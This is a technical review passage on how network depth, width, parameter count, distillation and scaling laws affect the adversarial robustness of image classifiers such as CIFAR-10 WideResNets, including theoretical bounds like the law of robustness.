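Xie and Yuille tested depth instead of width. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on adversarial ImageNet images only, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. To avoid problems with batch normalisation, they used its stored averages during the last ten epochs. The test attack took 2,000 PGD steps towards a random wrong class.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
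|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Under adversarial training, quadrupling the depth added 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 5.1 points of clean accuracy. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Under ordinary training, the same increase raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the gains levelled off after about 200 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that a 152-layer network, normally considered deep, still underfits adversarial images.

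The absolute figures look better than they would under an attack that counted any mistake as a success, because it is harder to make a network predict one random class out of 1,000. The comparison between depths is still useful, since every network faced the same attack.

### Width and depth together

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied network depth and width on CIFAR-10. They trained twelve WideResNets with PGD and early stopping, once on the standard 50,000 images and once with 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled. They tested each one with two attacks from AutoAttack and the one-class-at-a-time attack, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Each table cell gives robust accuracy without the extra images, then with them.

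| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network scored 2.4 points higher than the smallest without the extra images and 2.7 points higher with them. Not every increase in size helped; for example, with 34 layers and no extra images, a width of 15 was no better than a width of 10. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

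Increasing depth improved robustness more than increasing width for a similar training time. A network with 46 layers and a width of 15 and one with 28 layers and a width of 20 each took roughly five hours to train on the hardware used. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without the extra images and by 0.66 points with them.

Gowal and colleagues then combined several improvements, including the TRADES loss and averaged weights. With these and extra images, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.80% for a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million. Without extra images, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.20%, barely above the 56.86% of a WideResNet-34-20 with 186 million parameters.

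### When a wider network keeps the old settings

Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, questioned the benefit of width in 2021. They wrote the training objective as

clean loss + β · (worst-case loss − clean loss)

The weight β controls how strongly training penalises the damage an attack does. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary PGD training, and 0.5 gives the equal mix of clean and adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues used. TRADES has a similar form, with the weight 1/λ in place of β.

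Researchers often chose the regularisation weight on a small network and reused it on a large one, because tuning a large network takes a lot of compute. To test this practice, Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 PGD steps. They also measured "perturbation stability", the share of test images for which the attack does not change the network's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

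| Weight | Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy with the usual weight of 6, but raised it by a full percentage point with a weight of 18. The best weight rose with width, from 9 at width 1 to 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. The effect was larger for ordinary PGD training, where raising β from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78% but slightly lowered that of the narrowest.

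Wu and colleagues also conclude from the falling stability that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations, but the table does not support this well. Robust accuracy counts only predictions that are both stable and correct, so subtracting it from stability gives the share of stable mistakes. With a weight of 6, that share fell from 21.5% at width 1 to 13.1% at width 10, which explains the fall in stability, while the share of stable correct predictions rose by 6.4 points. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, 62.7% were still classified correctly after it at width 1, 64.5% at width 5 and 63.8% at width 10.

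They proved an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as the input changes. The bound applies to networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and it grows with the square root of the width. An upper bound does not show that trained networks become more sensitive as they get wider, but they also measured the steepest gradient found during each training attack, and it was generally steeper in wider networks.

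The advice to raise the regularisation weight also holds for other attacks. Under AutoAttack's FAB attack, for example, raising it from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's accuracy from 52.68% to 54.06%.

Wu and colleagues proposed width adjusted regularisation to avoid tuning every large network by hand. The developer finds the best weight for the robustness penalty on a very narrow network and records the ratio of clean loss to robustness penalty at the end of training. When a wider network trains, the program raises the weight if the ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it if the ratio is above. At width 10, the method chose a weight of 16.43 and reached a robust accuracy of 56.46%, almost the same as the 56.43% from manual tuning. The method took 50 hours of processor time, compared with 192 for manual tuning.

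### Where the extra parameters go

A WideResNet has three stages. The second and third each halve the height and width of the feature maps and double the number of filters, so a layer in the last stage has about sixteen times as many weights as one in the first. Most of the network's parameters are therefore near its output.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of the parameters in a large network reduce its robustness. The researchers started from a WideResNet-34-10, which has five blocks of layers in each of its three stages. They varied the number of blocks in each stage between one, three, five, seven and nine, and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

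Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Adding blocks to either of the first two stages improved robustness, but adding them to the last stage reduced it. The best design had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and reached a robust accuracy of 54.03% under a 20-step attack with 22 million parameters. The standard design ranked 45th, with 51.43% and 46 million parameters.

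Width followed the same pattern as depth. Narrowing only the last stage from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from 52.04% to 54.28% and reduced the parameters from 46 million to 17 million. Removing the last stage made the network about two points less robust than the standard design, so some capacity is necessary there. The standard network scored 51.43% in the depth experiments and 52.04% in the width experiments, so differences of half a point between single runs mean little.

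Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage most directly affects how sharply the output changes. When they narrowed this stage, the output changed less under attack.

In 2023, Huang, Lu and colleagues extended the search to more than 1,200 networks in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They tried 343 ways of distributing blocks among the three stages and 512 ways of distributing width. They report no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width, but their rank correlations were 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. If we ignore ties, the deeper of two randomly chosen networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61% of the time.

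The most robust networks again had a small last stage. On average, the numbers of blocks in their three stages were in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and the widths in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1. When width was traded for depth with the amount of computation fixed, robustness peaked at a ratio of about 7 : 3 between the total number of blocks and the sum of the three width factors. Making the network deeper and narrower than that quickly reduced robustness.

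The 7 : 3 rule measures depth as the number of blocks and width as the sum of the width factors. The smallest recommended network has 35 blocks and width factors that add up to 15. A WideResNet-28-10 needs about the same computation but has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30. Because the rule depends on these units, it applies to this family of networks and is not a general law about depth and width.

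### What reconciles the results

The studies differ in what they kept fixed. Wu and colleagues found no gain from extra width when they left the penalty unchanged, and the two architecture studies found that extra layers in the wrong place could be useless or harmful. Robustness increased when the researchers chose a good design and enlarged the whole network. The table shows this increase for three families of CIFAR-10 networks, with parameter counts in millions.

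| Family | Test | Robust accuracy at each size |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34 with a narrow last stage (2021) | 20-step PGD | 1.1: 50.90%; 4.3: 54.07%; 17: 54.99%; 38: 55.33%; 68: 55.35% |
| Standard WideResNets (2023) | AutoAttack | 37: 51.66%; 67: 51.97%; 128: 52.63%; 267: 52.80% |
| RobustResNets (2023) | AutoAttack | 19: 54.42%; 39: 55.49%; 76: 55.84%; 147: 56.29% |

Larger networks were more robust in every family, but the last increase in size added less than half a point in each. In the first row, quadrupling the number of parameters three times added 3.2, then 0.9, then 0.4 points. This helps explain why capacity seemed decisive in early work on small networks, while later work on large networks found that other choices mattered more.

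Design can matter more than size. The smallest RobustResNet, with 19 million parameters, had 1.6 points higher robust accuracy than a standard WideResNet with 267 million. RobustResNets have both a different shape and a redesigned block of layers. In the 2023 experiments, the new block added about three points and the new shape about two. Better training methods narrow the gap between the two designs. With the best recipes that used no extra data, the largest RobustResNet reached 61.10%, compared with 60.07% for the WideResNet-70-16.

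Networks with similar parameter counts can also differ in how much computation they need. The 2021 study compared its largest reshaped network with a standard WideResNet-34-12, which has about the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack, the reshaped network was more robust by 0.9 points after PGD training and by 1.6 after TRADES. But the 2023 study shows that the reshaped network needs twice as much computation per image, 19.1 billion operations instead of 9.6 billion. Moving parameters from the last stage to earlier ones makes a network slower because the early layers process larger feature maps. Some of the reshaped network's advantage may come from this extra computation.

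All of these comparisons use gradient attacks, whereas a 2025 study that linked larger networks to lower attack success used noise, masks and image corruptions.

### What can be done for small networks

When a network must stay small enough to run on a phone, changing its shape can make it more robust. In the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, a reshaped network with 4.3 million parameters reached 54.07% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about two points more than the standard design with 46 million. Applying their design rule to a network found by automated search reduced its parameters from 6.6 million to 2.5 million and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.98% to 50.54%. Wu and colleagues showed experimentally that a narrow network also needs a lighter robustness penalty than a wide one.

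Another approach is adversarial distillation, which is knowledge distillation on attacked images. A larger robust network, the teacher, supplies the label probabilities used to train a small one, the student. Results have been inconsistent. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, compared public robust networks as teachers and found that the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

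Their explanation starts with training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four network designs, using six methods (PGD training, TRADES and distillation from each of four teachers) with ten random seeds per method. They stopped training each network at its most robust epoch, then counted the training images that all 60 networks of a given design got wrong.

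| Network | Images that all 60 got wrong | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Lee and Chung infer that the smaller networks cannot represent the features these images require. The counts alone don't prove this, because a larger network may also memorise more of its training images. But they show that mislabelled or damaged images cannot be the whole problem, since larger networks fit many of the images that the smaller ones do not.

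A confident teacher can make the student less robust if the student finds no usable feature in some training images. With two classes, the training signal is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability for a label. Suppose the student gives each label 50% on such an image. If the teacher also gives 50%, the difference is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher gives the correct label 99%, the difference is 49 points at every step, and the student can reduce it only by memorising random details of that image. An attacker can later exploit the student's sensitivity to such details.

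Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a two-layer student designed to be unable to use one of the two robust features in the data. If the teacher is uncertain about images containing that feature, the student's error under attack on new, learnable images approaches zero. If the teacher is confident, or if the student is trained with ordinary adversarial training, the error is at least about one half. Because the theorem assumes that the student cannot use the feature, we cannot conclude from it that real small networks fail for this reason.

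They therefore tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18 students on a CIFAR-10 training set with up to 20% of the learnable images replaced by unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust overfitting worsened under PGD training and under a confident teacher, but robust test accuracy stayed stable under an uncertain teacher.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Entropy measures how evenly a teacher spreads its probabilities. It is 0 when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and 2.30 when it spreads it equally over ten. The table gives averages over the five methods at the end of training.

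| Teacher | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall from best to final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Under 20-step PGD, the two groups of students were 12.5 points apart at the end of training. Some of this difference comes from robust overfitting, and stopping each group at its best epoch would have removed roughly half the gap.

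Lee and Chung suggest a way to choose a teacher that takes little compute. The developer trains one network with PGD, collects the training images that it gets wrong at its most robust epoch, and attacks each candidate teacher on those images. The candidate whose predictions have the highest average entropy should be the best teacher. This works only among teachers that are confident about the learnable images, as the theory also requires. A network that gave every class a probability of 10% would have the highest possible entropy, but a student could learn nothing from it.

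## Why should a robust classifier need more parameters?

A robust classifier has to label every point in a region around each image correctly, so its decision boundary may need more bends than one that only separates the images themselves. Theorists have derived lower bounds on network size from this idea. The best known, the law of robustness, implies that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. These bounds depend on assumptions that photographs may not meet, and a network large enough to satisfy the bounds can still be easy to fool.

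### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues illustrated the need for capacity with a diagram in which a straight line separates two sets of points. A square around each point shows the permitted changes to it, and the line cuts through some of these squares. Separating the two sets of squares takes a more complicated boundary.

Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and class B has one point at (3, 1). The horizontal line y = 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary cannot be a straight line. Any line with both A squares on one side also has the region between them on that side, and that region includes part of the B square. A V-shaped boundary such as y = 1.5|x − 3| − 1.6 works because it passes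 above both A squares and below the B square.

The picture shows that robustness can require a more complicated boundary, but not how much more complicated or whether real images are arranged like this.

### When every simple classifier is fragile

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which simple classifiers can be accurate but only complex ones can be robust. In the first task, the label is +1 or −1, and each of many features equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The attacker may change every feature by 0.5. The table shows how some classifiers that predict the sign of the sum of their features would perform.

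| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 51% | 51% |
| Three features | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 40,000 features | 99.997% | 0% |
| 40,000 features, each rounded to +1 or −1 first | 99.997% | 99.997% |

With 40,000 features, the sum is typically 800 on the correct side of zero, but the attacker can move it by 20,000. Rounding undoes the attack because a change of 0.5 cannot alter a feature's sign. Of the four classifiers, only the last is nonlinear. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under attack, however many features there are.

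In Tsipras and colleagues' example, no classifier could avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Here the trade-off exists only among linear classifiers, so it would disappear with a richer class of classifiers. The remedy also resembles what Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels.

Rounding adds little to a linear classifier, but in Nakkiran's second task, robustness is exponentially harder than accuracy. The input is a string of bits z and one extra number, which is 0 or ε depending on the label. The label is g(z), where g takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number. An attacker with a budget of ε can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Nakkiran acknowledges that such functions are unlikely to appear in nature, but g could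 instead be a function too hard for networks of a particular size.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest slope between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs x and x′. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore limits how much any attack of a given size can change the output.

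In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on this constant for functions that fit noisy data. Take n training examples with d input values each and labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average squared error of the best possible prediction. If a function with p parameters has an average squared training error of σ² − γ or less, then with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors,

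Lip(f) is at least of order γ · √(nd/p)

A positive γ means the function has fitted some of the noise. Doing so with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 requires about nd parameters, whereas roughly n would be enough without regard to smoothness.

The theorem has two further assumptions. One is that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration. For some constant c, any function with Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

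P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

A normal distribution with variance 1/d in each direction has this property. Inputs drawn from it have a length of about 1, which sets the unit of distance in the law. The other assumption is that the weights are not enormous and that small changes to them have a limited effect on the output.

The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that any one of them fits the noise. To fit the data below the noise level, a function must have outputs that correlate with the random errors in the labels. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant on most inputs, typically varying by only L/√d. The probability that one fixed function matches the noise well enough is therefore at most about exp(−γ²nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms.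 Some function in the class can fit the noise only if p is at least about γ²nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

### The count for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p), leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor γ.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000, one per image | 55 |
| 6 million | 5.1 |
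| 36 million, a WideResNet-28-10 | 2.1 |
| 154 million, equal to nd | 1.0 |
| 267 million, a WideResNet-70-16 | 0.8 |

The networks typically used in this research are thus close to the size at which the bound stops mattering. On ImageNet, at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, nd exceeds 150 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any image classifier discussed so far.

The table leaves out large constant factors. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants, in which the bound is divided by 512. For a network with one parameter per CIFAR-10 image, this version's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 0.06 at best, instead of 55. It also requires enough data for the chosen γ. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, γ must be at least 0.69, which in a two-class problem would mean that at least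 22% of the labels were wrong. Such constants usually come from steps that simplify the proof and may be far from the true values, so the law is better evidence of how the required network size grows than of how many parameters a particular dataset needs.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law, which shows that the limit on the weights is necessary for networks of that depth. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved a bound without this limit for two-layer networks with m hidden units whose outputs are piecewise linear. The bound is of order γ√(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so this is the same law. The proof uses the kinks in the piecewise linear function. Kinks along different planes cannot cancel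 each other out, so a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot contain a kink sharper than 2L, however large the original weights are.

For high-dimensional, well-separated inputs, Shmalo also constructed two-layer networks with 2n hidden units that fit the data and whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded. In that setting, about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist, although training might not find it.

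The concentration assumption matters more for images, because nobody knows their exact distribution. Peter replaced isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks, the guaranteed bound falls to about √d · n/p, which reaches 1 at n√d parameters, or about 2.8 million on CIFAR-10 instead of 154 million.

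*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption for inputs in a bounded region. As Peter summarises its results, one bound is of order γ√(n/p), without the factor d, so it no longer implies that smooth fitting takes d times more parameters. Another is γn^(1/d), which holds for a network of any size. It reflects how close n points must be in d dimensions, since the function must be steep between neighbouring points with different noisy labels. For CIFAR-10, however, n^(1/d) is only 1.004.

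### Classifiers with discrete outputs

The original law concerns functions with continuous outputs, whereas a classifier's prediction jumps from one label to another. The Lipschitz constant of the underlying scores does not by itself measure the classifier's robustness, because dividing every score by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller but leaves the predictions, and therefore the adversarial examples, unchanged.

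Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead measure the distance from each input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They call the average of this distance class stability, S(f). For a finite set of classifiers, they define p as the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose that p is at least n, that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and that even the best classifier in the set has some unavoidable error. Then, with high probability, any classifier whose training error is lower than that by γ has

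S(f) less than about (1/γ) · √(p/(nd))

There is also a minimum term of order 1/√d, which matters only when p is close to n. Ignoring constants, the average distance can be about 1/55 of a typical CIFAR-10 image's length with one parameter per image, and about 1 times that length with nd parameters. A classifier that is highly stable and fits the data below the unavoidable error therefore again needs about nd parameters.

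Von Berg and colleagues extended the result to infinite sets of classifiers using a second measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the scores does not change this ratio. A score of size 2 with a Lipschitz constant of 10 cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.2, so the ratio gives a safe radius around the input.

They also trained ordinary networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy was at least 99%. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. They estimated each distance by enlarging an attack until it succeeded, so a weak attack would overestimate it. The experiments did not use adversarial training, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%.

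Two classifiers can also have the same average distance from images to the decision boundary but different robust accuracy. If half the images are 0.02 from the boundary and the rest are 0.38 from it, the average is 0.2, and an attack that can move images by 0.1 fools the classifier on half of them. If every image is 0.2 from the boundary, the average is the same, but the attack never succeeds.

### Training images and new images

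*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of parameters needed for robust accuracy itself. It proves that about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify n d-dimensional training examples robustly if the classes are well separated and the attack is small enough, and that at least about √(nd) are necessary in the worst case. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million and √(nd) is 12,400, and most practical networks have a parameter count between the two.

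Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) showed in *The Cost of Robustness* how the number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on the size of the attack. They measure attack size by ρ, the attack radius divided by half the distance between the closest training examples with different labels. When ρ is extremely small, robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. As ρ grows, some datasets of n examples with d input dimensions require a first hidden layer with at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) units. With CIFAR-10's values of n and d, this minimum is 31 units at ρ = 0.1 and 768 at ρ = 0.5. Connecting 768 units to the input takes about 2.4 million weights. The best construction at ρ = 0.5 uses on the order of 29 billion parameters, so the true requirement remains very uncertain.

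For new images, Li and colleagues proved that low robust test error requires, in the worst case, a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, d, even if a flat plane separates the two classes perfectly. Their proof places points on a grid in all dimensions except the last, then moves each point very slightly up or down in the last dimension, according to its label. A classifier that uses only the last dimension is perfect on clean inputs, but the attacker can erase that tiny difference. A robust classifier must instead store the label of every grid point, because the labels can follow any pattern. With five positions per dimension, there are 25 points when d = 3 and almost 10 million when d = 11.

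This is close to Nakkiran's second task, which combines an easy but fragile feature with a lookup table that no simple rule can replace. Photographs are unlikely to be so irregular. In the grid example, more parameters would not help a developer much, because no realistic training set could contain the labels of so many unrelated points.

Images may also occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Li and colleagues showed that if the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the required network size grows roughly exponentially with k instead of the number of pixels, d. They cite a study that compressed MNIST images to about ten dimensions. With k = 10 and d = 784, their lower bound exceeds one parameter only if the classes are less than about 0.11 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The usual MNIST perturbation budget of 0.3 assumes that the classes are more than 0.6 apart, and at that distance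 the bound is too low to constrain the size of an MNIST network.

Bubeck and Sellke had called the connection between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a connection for a function with Lipschitz constant L and an attack that can move inputs by r:

robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√(clean training error) + Lr)²

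All errors here are average squared errors. With a noise level of 0.25, no clean training error, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A smooth function that fits the noise is therefore robust on its training data but wrong on new data. But this lower bound is largest when r is zero, so it describes the error caused by fitting noise more than the error caused by resisting attacks. The resulting bound on L is again of order n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters. When More and colleagues considered only functions with small errors, the bound also depended on the attack radius.

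### Noise, dimension and the size of the attack

The law is weaker evidence about real networks than the table for CIFAR-10 suggests. The factor γ cannot exceed the noise level, which is about 0.04 if 1% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, γ√(nd/p) is then at most 2.2 with one parameter per image and at most 1 with about 240,000 parameters. The law does not apply to a network if training stops before the network fits the noise.

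A smaller effective dimension has a similar effect. Von Berg and colleagues note that for data on a suitable surface, d can be the surface's dimension instead of the number of pixels. If that dimension is ten, nd for MNIST falls from 47 million to 600,000. That would help explain how Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network could be so robust with at most a few million parameters.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is also stricter than the standard attack requires. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by about an eighth of its typical distance from the average image. If a function fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly and has a Lipschitz constant just below 8, such a change cannot flip its sign on any training image. By the same rough count as in the table, a constant of 8 needs only nd/64 parameters, or 2.4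 million. Networks many times larger still misclassify a large share of attacked test images, so the law cannot be the main reason for their errors.

Extra data provide another check, because under the law each additional example raises the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit. Adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 raises √(nd/p) for the WideResNet-70-16 from 0.8 to 2.5, which would suggest lower robust accuracy if the law were used to predict it. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, however, such images increased this network's robust accuracy by almost nine points. This does not contradict the law, which concerns smoothness while fitting noise, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images.

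### Is a large network enough?

The law gives a size below which smooth fitting is impossible, but it does not guarantee that training a larger network will produce a smooth function. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues, which found that models that train only the last layer on top of random features stayed non-robust at every size, while certain very wide networks reached the robustness that the law allows once they had about nd parameters. Von Berg and colleagues list the corresponding question for discrete classifiers as open.

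Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied networks so wide that their training behaves like a simpler method based on a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. The networks learn a smooth function from noisy values, with ordinary training. The error under attack compares the true value at the original input with the worst output nearby. For an attack radius r and a true function with smoothness s, the best achievable error is of order

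r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term is the error due to the attack, and the second is the usual error from learning with limited data. Networks trained with early stopping achieved this rate. When training continued until the networks fitted the noisy data exactly, their error under attack grew without limit as the dataset grew.

Hou and colleagues also examined a kernel method that fits noise with narrow spikes. Its predictions on clean inputs become accurate as the dataset grows, since the spikes occupy little space. But its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time, because an attacker only has to move an input onto a nearby spike.

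## How far can more parameters, data and compute take robustness?

Larger networks, better training methods and hundreds of millions of generated images have helped raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 44% for the first PGD-trained network to about 74%. A formula fitted to dozens of training runs predicts that further gains will be slow and accuracy will level off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that no longer match their labels. The more limited evidence on language models used as classifiers suggests that larger ones need less adversarial training relative to their size, although an attacker with more compute can still do more damage.

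### Training runs on generated images

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use these laws to split a computing budget between a larger network and more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

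They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images each. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make more. Most of these were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. With one generator, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 lowered the FID from 35.54 to 1.82. The best generator reached 1.65.

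Bartoldson and colleagues trained the networks using ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss and averaged weights, at the usual budget of 8/255. With few exceptions, they used each image only once in training a network, which left little opportunity for robust overfitting, in which networks memorise particular images. To save time, they tested most networks with 40 PGD steps, which gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

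If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, a training run takes about

7,822 × N × D

arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, where D counts tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. Part of the difference is the cost of the attack. An ordinary weight update takes about as much computation as running the network forwards three times, while one update here takes 27 times a forward run. The ten attack steps account for 20 of these, computing the outputs for the clean image for one, and the weight update for six. The rest of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, about 145 on average according to this formula.

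### The fitted formula

The main version of the law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two constants depend on image quality:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28,  E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

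Poor images therefore raise the loss that remains at the end and reduce how much a developer gains by generating more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of generated images that they had not used to fit it, and it predicted the losses well. The formula fitted poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, so they also fitted a more complicated version that could handle those.

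Take a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, and 100 million images from the best generator. The three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which gives a loss of 0.73. A separate straight-line fit converts this loss into accuracy under PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The result is 70.8%. Doubling the number of parameters would add about 0.7 points, and doubling the number of images about 1.2. Both exponents are small, so halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images.

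### Smaller networks and more images

For a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The formula gives the best compromise, known as the compute-optimal size. With good images, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times as much compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about three times as many images.

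This balance depends on image quality. In a simpler analysis, which took the lowest loss at each level of compute directly from the training curves, the exponent for network size was 0.73 with the worst images and 0.56 with good ones. When extra images are poor, the compute is better used on a larger network.

The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16, had an accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. According to the scaling laws, it was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters. Its accuracy was 71.59% under AutoAttack and 93.11% on clean images, and it needed less than a third as much computation to classify an image. The smaller network did better because it could train on more images with the same compute. Earlier comparisons that trained every network on the same images could not show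 this advantage.

A developer who wants a network that needs less compute to run can choose one smaller than the compute-optimal size and train it for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the size raises the training compute needed for the same loss by about 10%. Their published constants, which they rounded, give about 14%, because the smaller network needs 2.3 times as many images. A network a quarter of the optimal size needs almost eight times as many images and twice as much training compute. Below about a twentieth of the optimal size, no number of images is enough, because the size term alone would exceed the reducible part of the target loss.

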